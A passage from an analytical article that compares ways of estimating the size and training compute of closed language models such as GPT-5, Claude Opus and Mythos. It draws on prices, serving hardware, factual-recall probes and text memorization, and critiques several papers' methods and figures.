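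Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended even more on the assumed profit. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and delivered about 60 tokens per second. At that price and speed, a very efficient service might just break even on a model as large as GPT-4. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, so he inferred that Sonnet was smaller. He guessed 400 billion parameters, partly because Sonnet slowed down little on long texts.

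Both estimates take GPT-4's size from the 2023 leak. If GPT-4 was half as large as the leak claimed, an eighth of it would be about 110 billion parameters. But the conclusion that GPT-4o was considerably smaller than GPT-4 is more certain than either estimate, because it would otherwise be hard to explain why GPT-4o was much faster and a sixth of the price.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested a timing method on models of known size in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. They combined response times with the token probabilities that a service reports, and their estimates of parameter counts had an average error of about 53% for open models above 3 billion parameters. The largest of these models had only about 30 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. The full method also needs over 200 billion tokens,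 which would cost at least $1 million at Opus 4.6's prices.

### What fits in a rack

Vladimir Nesov, who also estimated Mythos's training compute, starts from the memory of the machines that serve a model. His rule for the largest practical size is:

maximum total parameters = racks × HBM per rack × ½ × 8 / bits per parameter.

The last factor converts bytes of HBM to parameters. The factor of one half leaves room for KV caches. If the parameters filled most of the memory, fewer users could share each read of them.

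A rack of Nvidia's GB200s has about 13.8 terabytes of HBM. For two racks and 4-bit parameters, the rule gives

2 × 13.8 trillion × ½ × 8/4 = 27.6 trillion parameters,

which Nesov rounds down to 27 trillion.

Nesov chose two racks because more would be too slow. When a model is spread over several racks, each holds some of the layers, and each token passes through the racks in turn. He wants at least 80 tokens per second and assumes that speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, so a pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. Reading all of a GB200's memory takes 24 milliseconds, so reading the half that holds parameters takes 12 milliseconds per rack. Reading the KV cache adds 12 milliseconds in total, because each rack reads only the caches of the users it is currently serving. Two racks therefore need 36 milliseconds, and three would need 48.

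The same steps give ceilings for other systems:

| System | HBM | Time to read it all | Systems in a row | Ceiling at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server (8 chips) | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server (8 chips) | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 13.8 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20.7 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

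These figures are ceilings on size. A model with 1 trillion parameters would also fit in two GB200 racks and run faster. Nesov expects the largest models to approach their ceilings eventually, because adding inactive parameters has little downside while they fit in memory. But he puts the largest models of 2026 at about 10 trillion parameters, little more than a third of the GB200 ceiling, because their developers lacked the training compute for anything bigger.

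The ceilings also depend on the assumptions. With two tokens per pass instead of three, the GB200 calculation allows only one rack and 13.8 trillion parameters in 4 bits, or 6.9 trillion in 8 bits. If users accept 40 tokens per second, three tokens per pass would allow five racks and 69 trillion parameters in 4 bits.

Developers can exceed a ceiling if they accept slower or costlier service. GPT-4's leaked size of 1.8 trillion parameters is above Nesov's ceiling for the H100 servers of 2023. He explains that OpenAI didn't yet need its model to reason at length quickly. Pope also thinks memory capacity isn't a firm obstacle, since a developer can spread a model's layers over more racks. In his view, larger racks help mainly because more chips can read the parameters at the same time.

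### Nesov's guesses for 2026

In an April 2026 forum thread, Nesov used the same approach to guess the sizes of particular models. He assumed 8-bit parameters for the largest ones and started from the hardware he thought each developer had in mind:

| Model | Assumed hardware | HBM | Half of it, at 8 bits | Nesov's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | H100 server | 0.64 TB | 0.32 trillion | 0.3–0.9 trillion |
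| Claude Opus 4 | Trainium 2 Ultra rack | 6 TB | 3 trillion | 3 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 ("Spud") | GB200 or GB300 rack | 14 or 20 TB | 7 or 10 trillion | 6–7 trillion |
| Claude Mythos | Google TPUv7 pod | 1,770 TB | 885 trillion | 10 trillion |

The guess for Opus 4 is based directly on the rule. The upper figure for GPT-5 is based on Chinese open models, which are too large to run efficiently on one H100 server. Nesov doubted that OpenAI would need more than 900 billion parameters to reach GPT-5's quality.

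The rule doesn't help with Mythos, because a full pod of Google's chips could hold a model almost 90 times as large as his guess of 10 trillion. He chose that figure as a reasonable step up from Opus, and it was already widely rumoured at the time.

He had a separate argument from training compute. If Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10²⁷ FLOP and used 120 tokens per active parameter, the earlier formula for splitting compute between parameters and tokens gives

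√(10²⁷ / (6 × 120)) ≈ 1.2 trillion active parameters.

The ratio of 120 comes from multiplying two results. Meta's work on Llama 3 suggested about 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, and another paper found that the best ratio is three times as high when an eighth of the parameters are active. At that share, 1.2 trillion active parameters would mean nearly 10 trillion in total. Nesov thought the true active count was probably lower, perhaps 800 billion, because Anthropic would want cheaper input tokens.

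The calculation assumes Anthropic split its compute between parameters and training tokens in the most efficient way. With DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400 tokens per active parameter, the same compute would give 650 billion active parameters, and with Trinity Large's ratio of 1,300 it would give 360 billion. Halving the compute, as in Greenblatt's estimate, lowers the original result to about 830 billion. One reader argued that, according to newer scaling research, the best ratio rises with compute, which would also mean a smaller model, but Nesov expected it to stay roughly stable.

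Pope assumes a much smaller model, guessing on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a frontier model has around 100 billion active parameters, "maybe a bit larger". He reasons that a developer should spend about as much on training a model as on serving it. At 50 million tokens per second for two months, a model would serve over 200 trillion tokens, so he expects pretraining to use a similar number. Combined with his guess of 100 billion active parameters, that implies about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a tenth of Nesov's figure for Mythos. Pope wasn't estimating Mythos, so the two may be describing different models.

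### The argument for a larger GPT-5

The commenter who took Nvidia's slides as evidence of a 2-trillion-parameter GPT-5 thought about 100 billion of those parameters were active. He also objected to Nesov's method for reasons that don't depend on the slides.

The commenter questioned why OpenAI would design its main model for H100s when it was already receiving Blackwell chips. By his reading of Epoch AI's estimates, Microsoft had slightly more compute in Blackwell chips than in Hopper chips (the H100's generation) in the quarter when GPT-5 came out. Nesov replied that a flagship model has to run on every kind of chip because a developer can't be sure of demand in advance. The commenter answered that OpenAI could use the older chips for experiments, image and video generation, and older language models, and could send free users to a smaller model if demand was too high. This answer is convincing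 and removes much of the reason to expect GPT-5 to fit on an H100 server.

The commenter also thought that developers were moving to 4-bit serving, which Blackwell chips support directly. At 4 bits, a 2-trillion-parameter model needs 1 terabyte of memory, and a server with eight B200s has 1.5. Nesov had assumed 8 bits as a cautious choice for the largest models, where quality matters most. The commenter later suggested that OpenAI served the original GPT-5 at 8 bits and switched to 4 bits with GPT-5.4. At 8 bits, an original GPT-5 with 2 trillion parameters would have needed 2 terabytes, more than one B200 server holds.

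These two choices account for most of the disagreement. Nesov's rule gives 0.32 trillion parameters for one H100 server in 8 bits and about 1.5 trillion for one B200 server in 4 bits. Neither man had direct evidence of which servers or number format OpenAI used. Nesov also allowed that GPT-5.4 might be a new and larger model.

The commenter also objected to the share of parameters that Nesov assumes are active, usually one in eight, which is close to the leaked figures for GPT-4. Most large open models activate far fewer, about one in 20, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 activates about one in 30. Nesov thinks Chinese developers chose such low shares because they lacked the compute to train more active parameters, and added inactive ones to compensate. That may be true, but the French company Mistral also activates only about one in 20. If Mythos had 10 trillion parameters and the same share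 as Kimi K2, only about 330 billion would be active, well below Nesov's guess of 800 billion.

In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. GPT-5 would count in favour of this forecast if the estimate of 2 trillion parameters is right and the leaked GPT-4 figure is correct, but against it if the estimate of 900 billion is right.

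### Do prices reveal active parameters?

Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6, according to CloudPrice's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It launched Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens. If the cost of processing input is proportional to the number of active parameters, and Anthropic has the same profit margin and hardware costs for both models, Mythos 5 has twice as many active parameters as Opus 4.6. Nesov finds this plausible because doubling the active parameters would take about four times the training compute at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

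To get an absolute number, suppose Anthropic uses H100s at $2 an hour, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. Every trillion active parameters then costs about $1.40 per million input tokens. The inferred size depends on the gross margin, the share of the price left after paying for the chips:

| Gross margin on input tokens | Active parameters, Opus 4.6 | Active parameters, Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
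| 0% | 3.6 trillion | 7.1 trillion |
| 50% | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| 70% | 1.1 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| 90% | 0.36 trillion | 0.71 trillion |

Nesov considers a margin of about 70% possible for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic may not earn the same margin on Mythos 5. Mythos would have six times as many active parameters as Opus if Anthropic earned 90% on Opus and 70% on Mythos, but fewer than half as many if it earned 50% on Opus and 90% on Mythos. The list price also overstates what customers pay for text they send repeatedly. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic charged a tenth as much for stored input as for new input, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*.

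A model's price can fall sharply without any change in its size. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 from $10 to $2 for input and from $40 to $8 for output (Willison, 2025). An outsider who assumed that price was proportional to size would have concluded that o3 had shrunk by 80%. However, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), the announcement on OpenAI's forum, described it as the "Same exact model—just cheaper" and credited improvements to its serving software. Willison also quotes Ted Sanders, an OpenAI research manager, as saying that the company had not even reduced the precision of the weights.

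Running costs can change just as much without customers noticing. The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reports that OpenAI more than halved the cost of running its models through internal improvements.

Price is a poor guide to size even for open models, whose sizes are public. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the listed prices of large open models in late 2025 and found that neither total nor active parameters fully explained them. Models with similar active parameter counts had different prices, and many hosting companies charged close to the original developer's price.

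Finer details of a price list have the same weakness. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope and his host take output prices that are five times input prices as a sign that memory limits output. But Anthropic used the same ratio for Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, so it may be the company's pricing policy.

Pope also used the fact that Google charges 50% more for Gemini 3.1 prompts above 200,000 tokens. He assumed that at that length, reading the KV cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic. With 100 billion active parameters, the cache would then take up about 1.7 kilobytes per token. With 1 trillion, it would take up about 17 kilobytes, so outsiders can't infer the model's size from the price step unless they know the size of the cache.

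Ranking Anthropic's models by price would also give an odd order of sizes. The company charged $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4, then cut the price to $5 with Opus 4.5 without saying whether the model was smaller. If price were proportional to active parameters, Mythos 5 would have a third fewer than Opus 4, but a leaked Anthropic draft described the Mythos tier as larger than the company's Opus models.

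## Inferring size and compute from a model's answers

Prices and speeds depend on a developer's chips, software and profit margin as well as on the model. Two papers from spring 2026 avoid those complications by using only the text a model writes. One uses answers to obscure factual questions, and the other uses how well models continue famous books. Both compare a closed model's results with those of open models whose sizes are public. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with ordinary benchmark scores, but estimates training compute rather than size.

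### Facts a model has to store

A model can work out 17 times 24 by reasoning, but it can recall that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810 only if training has stored the date in its parameters. Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training methods therefore let small models catch up with large ones at reasoning, but not at recalling obscure facts.

Earlier experiments found that language models store about 2 to 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Storing a year from the past five centuries takes about nine bits, or 2.5 to 4.5 parameters. Li presents this as a lower bound on size, but taken literally, the bound for all 1,400 questions in the test is only about 6,300 parameters. The test is informative because a model that can date one randomly chosen small town has probably learned about a great many others. Nobody can count how many, so the method relies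 on measuring how scores rise with size in open models.

In a mixture-of-experts model, total parameters should predict scores better than active parameters, since training spreads facts across all the experts. Among 41 such models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for active parameters.

The questions are divided into seven tiers of 200, ranging in difficulty from the capital of Norway to the river that the Bolshaya Khopa, in northern Russia, flows into. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. It couldn't reliably write hard ones because it can only write questions about facts it has learned, so Li took most of the rest from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists' publications. For each scientist, a model has to give the person's field and name a paper, system, institution or co-author, which makes it harder to guess correctly.

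Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing size, from 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Scores were therefore bound to rise with size among those six models, so the real test is whether they also rise with size among the other open models. A later audit removed 89 faulty questions, mostly about researchers who share a name, leaving 1,311.

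### From a score to a parameter count

A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242,

where N is the number of total parameters in billions. Ten times as many parameters add about 16 percentage points. The line explains 91% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.910). Solving it for N gives

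N = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159).

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 leaves 0.584, and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67. Ten to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion. A score one percentage point higher would have raised the estimate by 16%.

To measure the error, Li removed each open model in turn, refitted the line and predicted the size of the missing model. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction:

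| Model | Score | Estimated total parameters | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.68–6.9 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.62–6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.61–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (with reasoning) | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.50–5.1 trillion |
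| Grok 4.20 | 69.3% | 0.69 trillion | 0.22–2.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

The size estimate for GPT-5.5 is about a third larger than the one for Claude Fable 5, but that is weak evidence about which model is larger. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-5.5 is larger is only about 62%. The chance that it is larger than Opus 4.6, whose estimate is about a third of GPT-5.5's, is about 86%. To be 95% sure of a ranking, one estimate has to be about 5.2 times the other, which corresponds to a gap of 11 percentage points in the scores. Models from the same developer may share the same errors, which would make comparisons between them more reliable, but changes in how often they refuse to answer can distort even those comparisons.

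### Refusals, reasoning and scoring rules

Li calls the results "effective" sizes, meaning the number of parameters a typical open model would need to get the same score. A model gets no credit for questions it declines to answer, even if it has learned the answers, so its effective size can be far below its real one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fitted line, these scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Li attributes most of the drop to refusals and treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. The Opus models show the same pattern. With reasoning turned off, the estimates fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8.

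Letting a model reason before it answers can also change the estimate, although its parameter count stays the same. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.1 is about 100 billion parameters without reasoning and 847 billion with it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the estimate rises from 181 billion to 2.2 trillion with reasoning. The average gain from reasoning across 30 models was only 2.3 percentage points, but an outsider can't tell in advance which closed models will be exceptions.

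The scoring rule matters too. In an earlier version of the paper, wrong answers cost a full point, which favoured models that admit ignorance. Li now gives zero for both wrong answers and refusals, which favours models that guess. The line fits about equally well either way, but the choice can reverse the order of two models:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (without reasoning) |
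|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| Half a point | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| One point | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Two points | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

Li dropped the penalty after two LessWrong users, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the original paper described one way of handling negative scores but used another. With a one-point penalty, that difference alone moved the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 1.5 trillion to 4.9 trillion parameters. Removing the penalty is sensible because it leaves nothing to adjust, but it doesn't make the estimates for cautious models more accurate.

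Wrong answers can also indicate whether two models share a pretrained base, which helps outsiders count training runs. Separately trained models rarely invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions they both got wrong. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the share was below 10%, which Li treats as typical of separate training. OpenAI may have trained a new base for GPT-5.1 or changed the old one heavily. The comparisons between successive GPT-5 versions involve only 11 to 48 shared errors each, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

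### Continuing famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on 37 texts that nearly every large training dataset contains, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Each model receives 4 to 24 consecutive words from a text and has to supply the next one. Larger models answer correctly more often.

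For each text, Nikolić sampled 100 places at each of six lengths, asked every question in five phrasings, and counted the model as correct if any of its five answers was right. With four obscure texts added for comparison, this takes 123,000 prompts per model. The result is 444 numbers, the accuracies for every text and length, both as measured and after subtracting the accuracy on the obscure texts.

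A standard technique, principal component analysis, then finds the weighted combination of those numbers that varies most between models. Calling that combination z, Nikolić fitted this curve to 19 dense models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters:

parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z).

The technique finds whatever differs most between the models, and Nikolić has to assume that this is mainly size. The fit supports the assumption, with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić held out each model in turn, every predicted size was within a factor of two of the real one. This looks more accurate than the knowledge test, but the models here cover a much narrower range of sizes and include no mixture-of-experts designs. The only two above 124 billion parameters are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

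Since most frontier models are probably mixtures of experts, Nikolić claims only lower bounds for closed models. One bound is half the estimate from the curve. The other is the size of the largest dense model that the closed model clearly beats when the two are compared text by text. The paper reports the higher of the two.

Nikolić reported that, on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound was always below the true size, at 11% to 86% of it. But for WizardLM-2 8x22B, the model with the 86% figure, the bound was about 7% too high. Microsoft built that model on Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters, and the bound was 151 billion. The listed size was 176 billion, which is evidently eight times 22 billion. This multiplication counts the shared layers eight times, as the early figures for GPT-4 did.

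The method also assumes that developers expose their models to the famous texts about equally. In support, Nikolić shows that models largely agree on which of the 37 texts are easiest to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.906, compared with only 0.428 for the four obscure texts. But the same texts would still be easiest for a model trained twice as long on everything, so this agreement doesn't show that exposure was equal. Rankings of four texts are also much noisier than rankings of 37, so the difference between the correlations is weaker evidence than it looks.

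### Where the two papers disagree

Nikolić compared the two methods using the earlier version of the knowledge test. The table below uses the revised version and estimates each model's parameter count from its score with reasoning off, because the text method requires that setting.

| Model | Estimate from Li's line | Estimate from Nikolić's curve | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 866 billion | 433 billion |
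| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 760 billion | 563 billion | 405 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 572 billion | 405 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 99 billion | 49 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 390 billion | 139 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500 billion | 21 billion | 12 billion |

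The estimates for GPT-4.1 differ by a factor of 18, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because one is 2.2 trillion parameters and the other is a minimum of 111 billion. The papers do conflict on Claude Sonnet 4, where the knowledge test's prediction interval ends at about 157 billion parameters, well below the other paper's minimum of 405 billion. The text method is more believable here, because even a model that often declines to answer is unlikely to refuse a request for the next word of *Hamlet*. It also gives almost the same size for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, which fits the explanation that Sonnet 4 scored badly on factual questions because it kept declining to answer them.

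Refusals don't explain why the two methods disagree about OpenAI's models. By the knowledge test, GPT-4.1 is nearly three times as large as Sonnet 4.6, but by the text method it is less than a quarter as large. When GPT-4.1 doesn't answer a hard question correctly, it guesses 98–99% of the time, which helps it under the new scoring rule. The text method's estimate would be low if reciting text depends more on active parameters, as it may, and OpenAI's models use a small share of their parameters at a time, as they may. OpenAI may also have trained its models not to reproduce books. Neither paper's results can distinguish between these explanations.

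Nikolić takes the equal lower bounds for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 as a sign that OpenAI works under a "strict parameter ceiling". The shared bound of 111 billion parameters is the size of Cohere's Command A, the largest dense model that all three clearly beat. It doesn't show a ceiling, because models of very different sizes could have beaten Command A. The similar estimates from the curve are better evidence, but the curve is unreliable for mixtures of experts.

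The papers also disagree about whether Anthropic's smallest model grew. The text method gives a lower bound of 35 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 49 billion for Haiku 4.5. The knowledge test gives a lower estimate for the newer model, which Nikolić attributed to refusals combined with the penalty for wrong answers. But the estimate still falls from about 78 billion to 28 billion without the penalty, so the penalty can't be the main cause.

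### Are closed models like the open ones?

Both methods assume that size and test results are related in the same way in closed models as in the open models used for calibration. The largest closed models are probably larger than any of those open models. The knowledge test has calibration models at only two sizes of a trillion parameters or more, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion, and its estimate for GPT-5.5 is roughly three times the larger of these. Fitting the line to mixture-of-experts models alone raises that estimate to 5.5 trillion, a small change compared with the prediction interval. The text method has to extrapolate above 405 billion parameters.

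Training data may differ as well. Recall depends on how often the training text mentions a fact, and companies with money can license archives that open developers don't have. In the three hardest tiers, 43% of the questions are about computer scientists, so a model trained on more computer-science papers than usual would appear larger than it is. Li is inconsistent about whether the questions are public. If they are, future models could train on them and appear larger too.

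Training methods are the hardest difference to allow for. Li left out of the calibration open models that refused excessively or whose later training had damaged their recall. Such models are easy to recognise when their sizes are public, but nobody can do the same for a closed model. The full results show how large the misses can be:

| Open model | Actual parameters | Estimate from the line |
|---|---|---|
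| MiniMax-M1 | 456 billion | 16 billion |
| Hermes 3 405B | 405 billion | 22 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |

The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Flash is more than five times too high, so a result from this test isn't necessarily a lower bound. The paper's account of its errors is also unreliable in places. The text lists Nemotron-70B among the worst misses, with a predicted size of about 490 billion parameters, but the full results give a prediction of 86 billion. That passage may be left over from the earlier version.

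Size estimates for models from the same developer also tend to err in the same direction. For example, several of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM models recall as much as open models about three times their size. The 93 calibration models therefore provide fewer than 93 independent tests, and estimates for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could be consistently too high or too low.

Ordinary progress in training seems unlikely to make the calibration obsolete quickly, at least for models trained like today's open ones. At a given size, open models' scores have risen by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which Li could not distinguish from no change. Even a rise of 0.33 points a month, the top of the 95% confidence interval, would inflate estimates by a factor of only about 1.8 a year.

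### One exact dimension

Researchers can sometimes get an exact figure from a model's outputs instead of a wide interval. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of several commercial models, which is the number of values a model uses to represent each token as it passes through the layers. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make this harder.

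Width alone doesn't determine size, because a model can have any number of layers and experts. A common rule gives a dense model about 12 × width² parameters per layer. Applied to DeepSeek-V3, which has a width of 7,168 and 61 layers, the rule gives about 38 billion parameters. That happens to be close to the model's active parameter count, but it is about 94% below the total.

### Reading training compute off a benchmark score

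Knowing a model's total parameters or width isn't enough to determine its training compute. When Epoch AI has little information about a model's design or hardware, it may estimate compute from benchmark results. For each benchmark, it collects scores for models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of an odd result on any one. Epoch AI checks the method by holding out some scores, and combines the compute estimate with whatever it can learn about the developer's hardware.

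Because the curve is S-shaped, a small difference in score near the top of a benchmark changes the estimate a lot. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted such a curve to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models. It found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. At that rate, raising a score from 50% to 53% takes 1.4 times the compute, while raising it from 90% to 93% takes 3.1 times.

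A bigger problem is that developers keep learning to get higher scores from the same compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress alone made training 7.5 times as efficient between their first period (ending in September 2023) and their last (ending in March 2025). A curve from the first period would overestimate the compute of a typical model from the last by the same factor. It would also have given a badly wrong estimate for GPT-5, which probably outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

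Epoch AI therefore recommends fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. For leading models from 2024, it used models at least about as efficient as Llama 3. But outsiders have to guess how efficient a closed model is, and efficiency varies widely even within one company. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles on MMLU-Pro, and a 186-fold difference on a mathematics benchmark. An estimate from one MMLU-Pro score could thus be off by a factor of six in either direction and still be within the middle 80% of cases.

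Li's comparison of ordinary benchmarks suggests that some drift much faster than others:

| Benchmark | Variation in scores explained by model size | Monthly gain at a given size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 90% | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 69% | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% | 1.99 |

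These gains don't reflect efficiency alone, because newer models of the same size often train on more text and so use more compute. The SimpleQA figures also come from only ten models. Still, a curve based on science questions will go out of date sooner than one based on factual recall. Recall mainly tracks total size, though, so it is less useful for estimating compute.

The other weakness appears when someone uses the estimates to study how compute affects scores. If a model's compute was read off the curve, plotting its score against that compute puts it back on the curve. A study with many such models would find a tight relationship created by the method. Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude these estimates from such studies and labels them in its database to make that possible.

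### The data behind "Secret Sauce"

Mertens and colleagues also relied on outside estimates when they studied whether leading developers owe their success to private techniques or to more compute. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Their analysis required compute figures for models whose developers don't publish them, so for 16 models they took parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.AI, the website where Alan Thompson also listed the leaked figures for GPT-4. They acknowledge that these numbers are very uncertain. If Thompson judged a model's size partly by how good it was, the study would have the same circularity as one based on Epoch AI's benchmark estimates.

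One of those models, GPT-4.5, is the paper's main example of the recent frontier. The researchers estimate its training compute at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 15 times the middle estimate from chips and training time, 2.6 × 10²⁶. They compare it with Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. On their figures, the extra compute would have added 2.9, more than the whole gain. With the lower compute estimate and the same slope, it would have added 2.0, or about 80% of the gain. Compute would still be the largest factor, but better methods could explain some of the rest.

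Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and report that scaling remains the main source of progress at the frontier. But this also removes GPT-4.5, which leaves DeepSeek-V3 as the top model. The paper puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high. The operation count gives this figure if one multiplies by all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones.

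Correcting the error changes the result of the check. DeepSeek-V3's score of 73.2% is 1.8 above Llama 2's in log-odds (the paper prints 2.5, which is the figure for GPT-4.5). The researchers attribute 1.5 of the gain to compute, but with the correct 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the same slope, compute accounts for only about 0.5, little more than a quarter. This isn't a full reanalysis, because recalculating compute for every mixture-of-experts model could also change the slope. The same overcount may help explain why the researchers rate DeepSeek as the least efficient of the ten major developers they studied.

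## Comparing the estimates, grading them and using them in forecasts

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stated the size of Claude Opus, Claude Mythos or any GPT-5 model, so every figure below is reported or inferred. Sizes are total parameters in trillions, unless marked "active".

| Version | Evidence | Date | Label | Size | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, version not given | Musk's comparison with Grok | April 2026 | Reported | 5 | 4.2–6.3, from rounding alone |
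| Claude Opus 4 | Nesov, server memory | April 2026 | Inferred | 3 | none given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Speed on Amazon's service | undated | Inferred | 3.6, if chips read every expert | 0.08–0.16 active, if they don't |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Input price | February 2026 | Inferred | 1.1 active | 0.36–3.6 active |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Li, factual recall | mid-2026 | Inferred | 1.6 | 0.50–5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Nikolić, continuing texts | spring 2026 | Inferred | at least 0.43 | no upper limit |
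| GPT-5, if Nvidia meant it | Nvidia's slides | March 2026 | Reported | 2 | none given |
| GPT-5 | Nesov, server memory | April 2026 | Inferred | under 1 | 0.3–0.9 |
| GPT-5 | Li, factual recall | mid-2026 | Inferred | 2.0 | 0.61–6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Nikolić, continuing texts | spring 2026 | Inferred | at least 0.11 | no upper limit |
| GPT-5.5 | Nesov, server memory | April 2026 | Inferred | 6–7 | none given |
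| GPT-5.5 | Li, factual recall | mid-2026 | Inferred | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |
| "Mythos 5", before its release | Websites with no traceable source | March 2026 | Reported | 10 | none given |
| Claude Mythos | Nesov, step up from Opus | April 2026 | Inferred | 10 | none given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Input price | June 2026 | Inferred | 2.1 active | 0.71–7.1 active |
| Claude Mythos 5 | "Industry estimates" in the Financial Times | August 2026 | Reported | 8 | none given |
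| Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model | Li, factual recall | mid-2026 | Inferred | 3.5 | 1.1–11.2 |

Li's interval for Opus 4.6 contains nearly every other figure for Opus, but its upper end is ten times its lower end, so it would contain most guesses. The figures also describe different models. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to questions both had missed. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of nine such questions, which suggests they share a base model. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 matched on only three of 33, and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on none of 15. If Anthropic changed the base model after Opus 4.1, Nesov's 3 trillion for Opus 4 and Li's 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6 could both be right.

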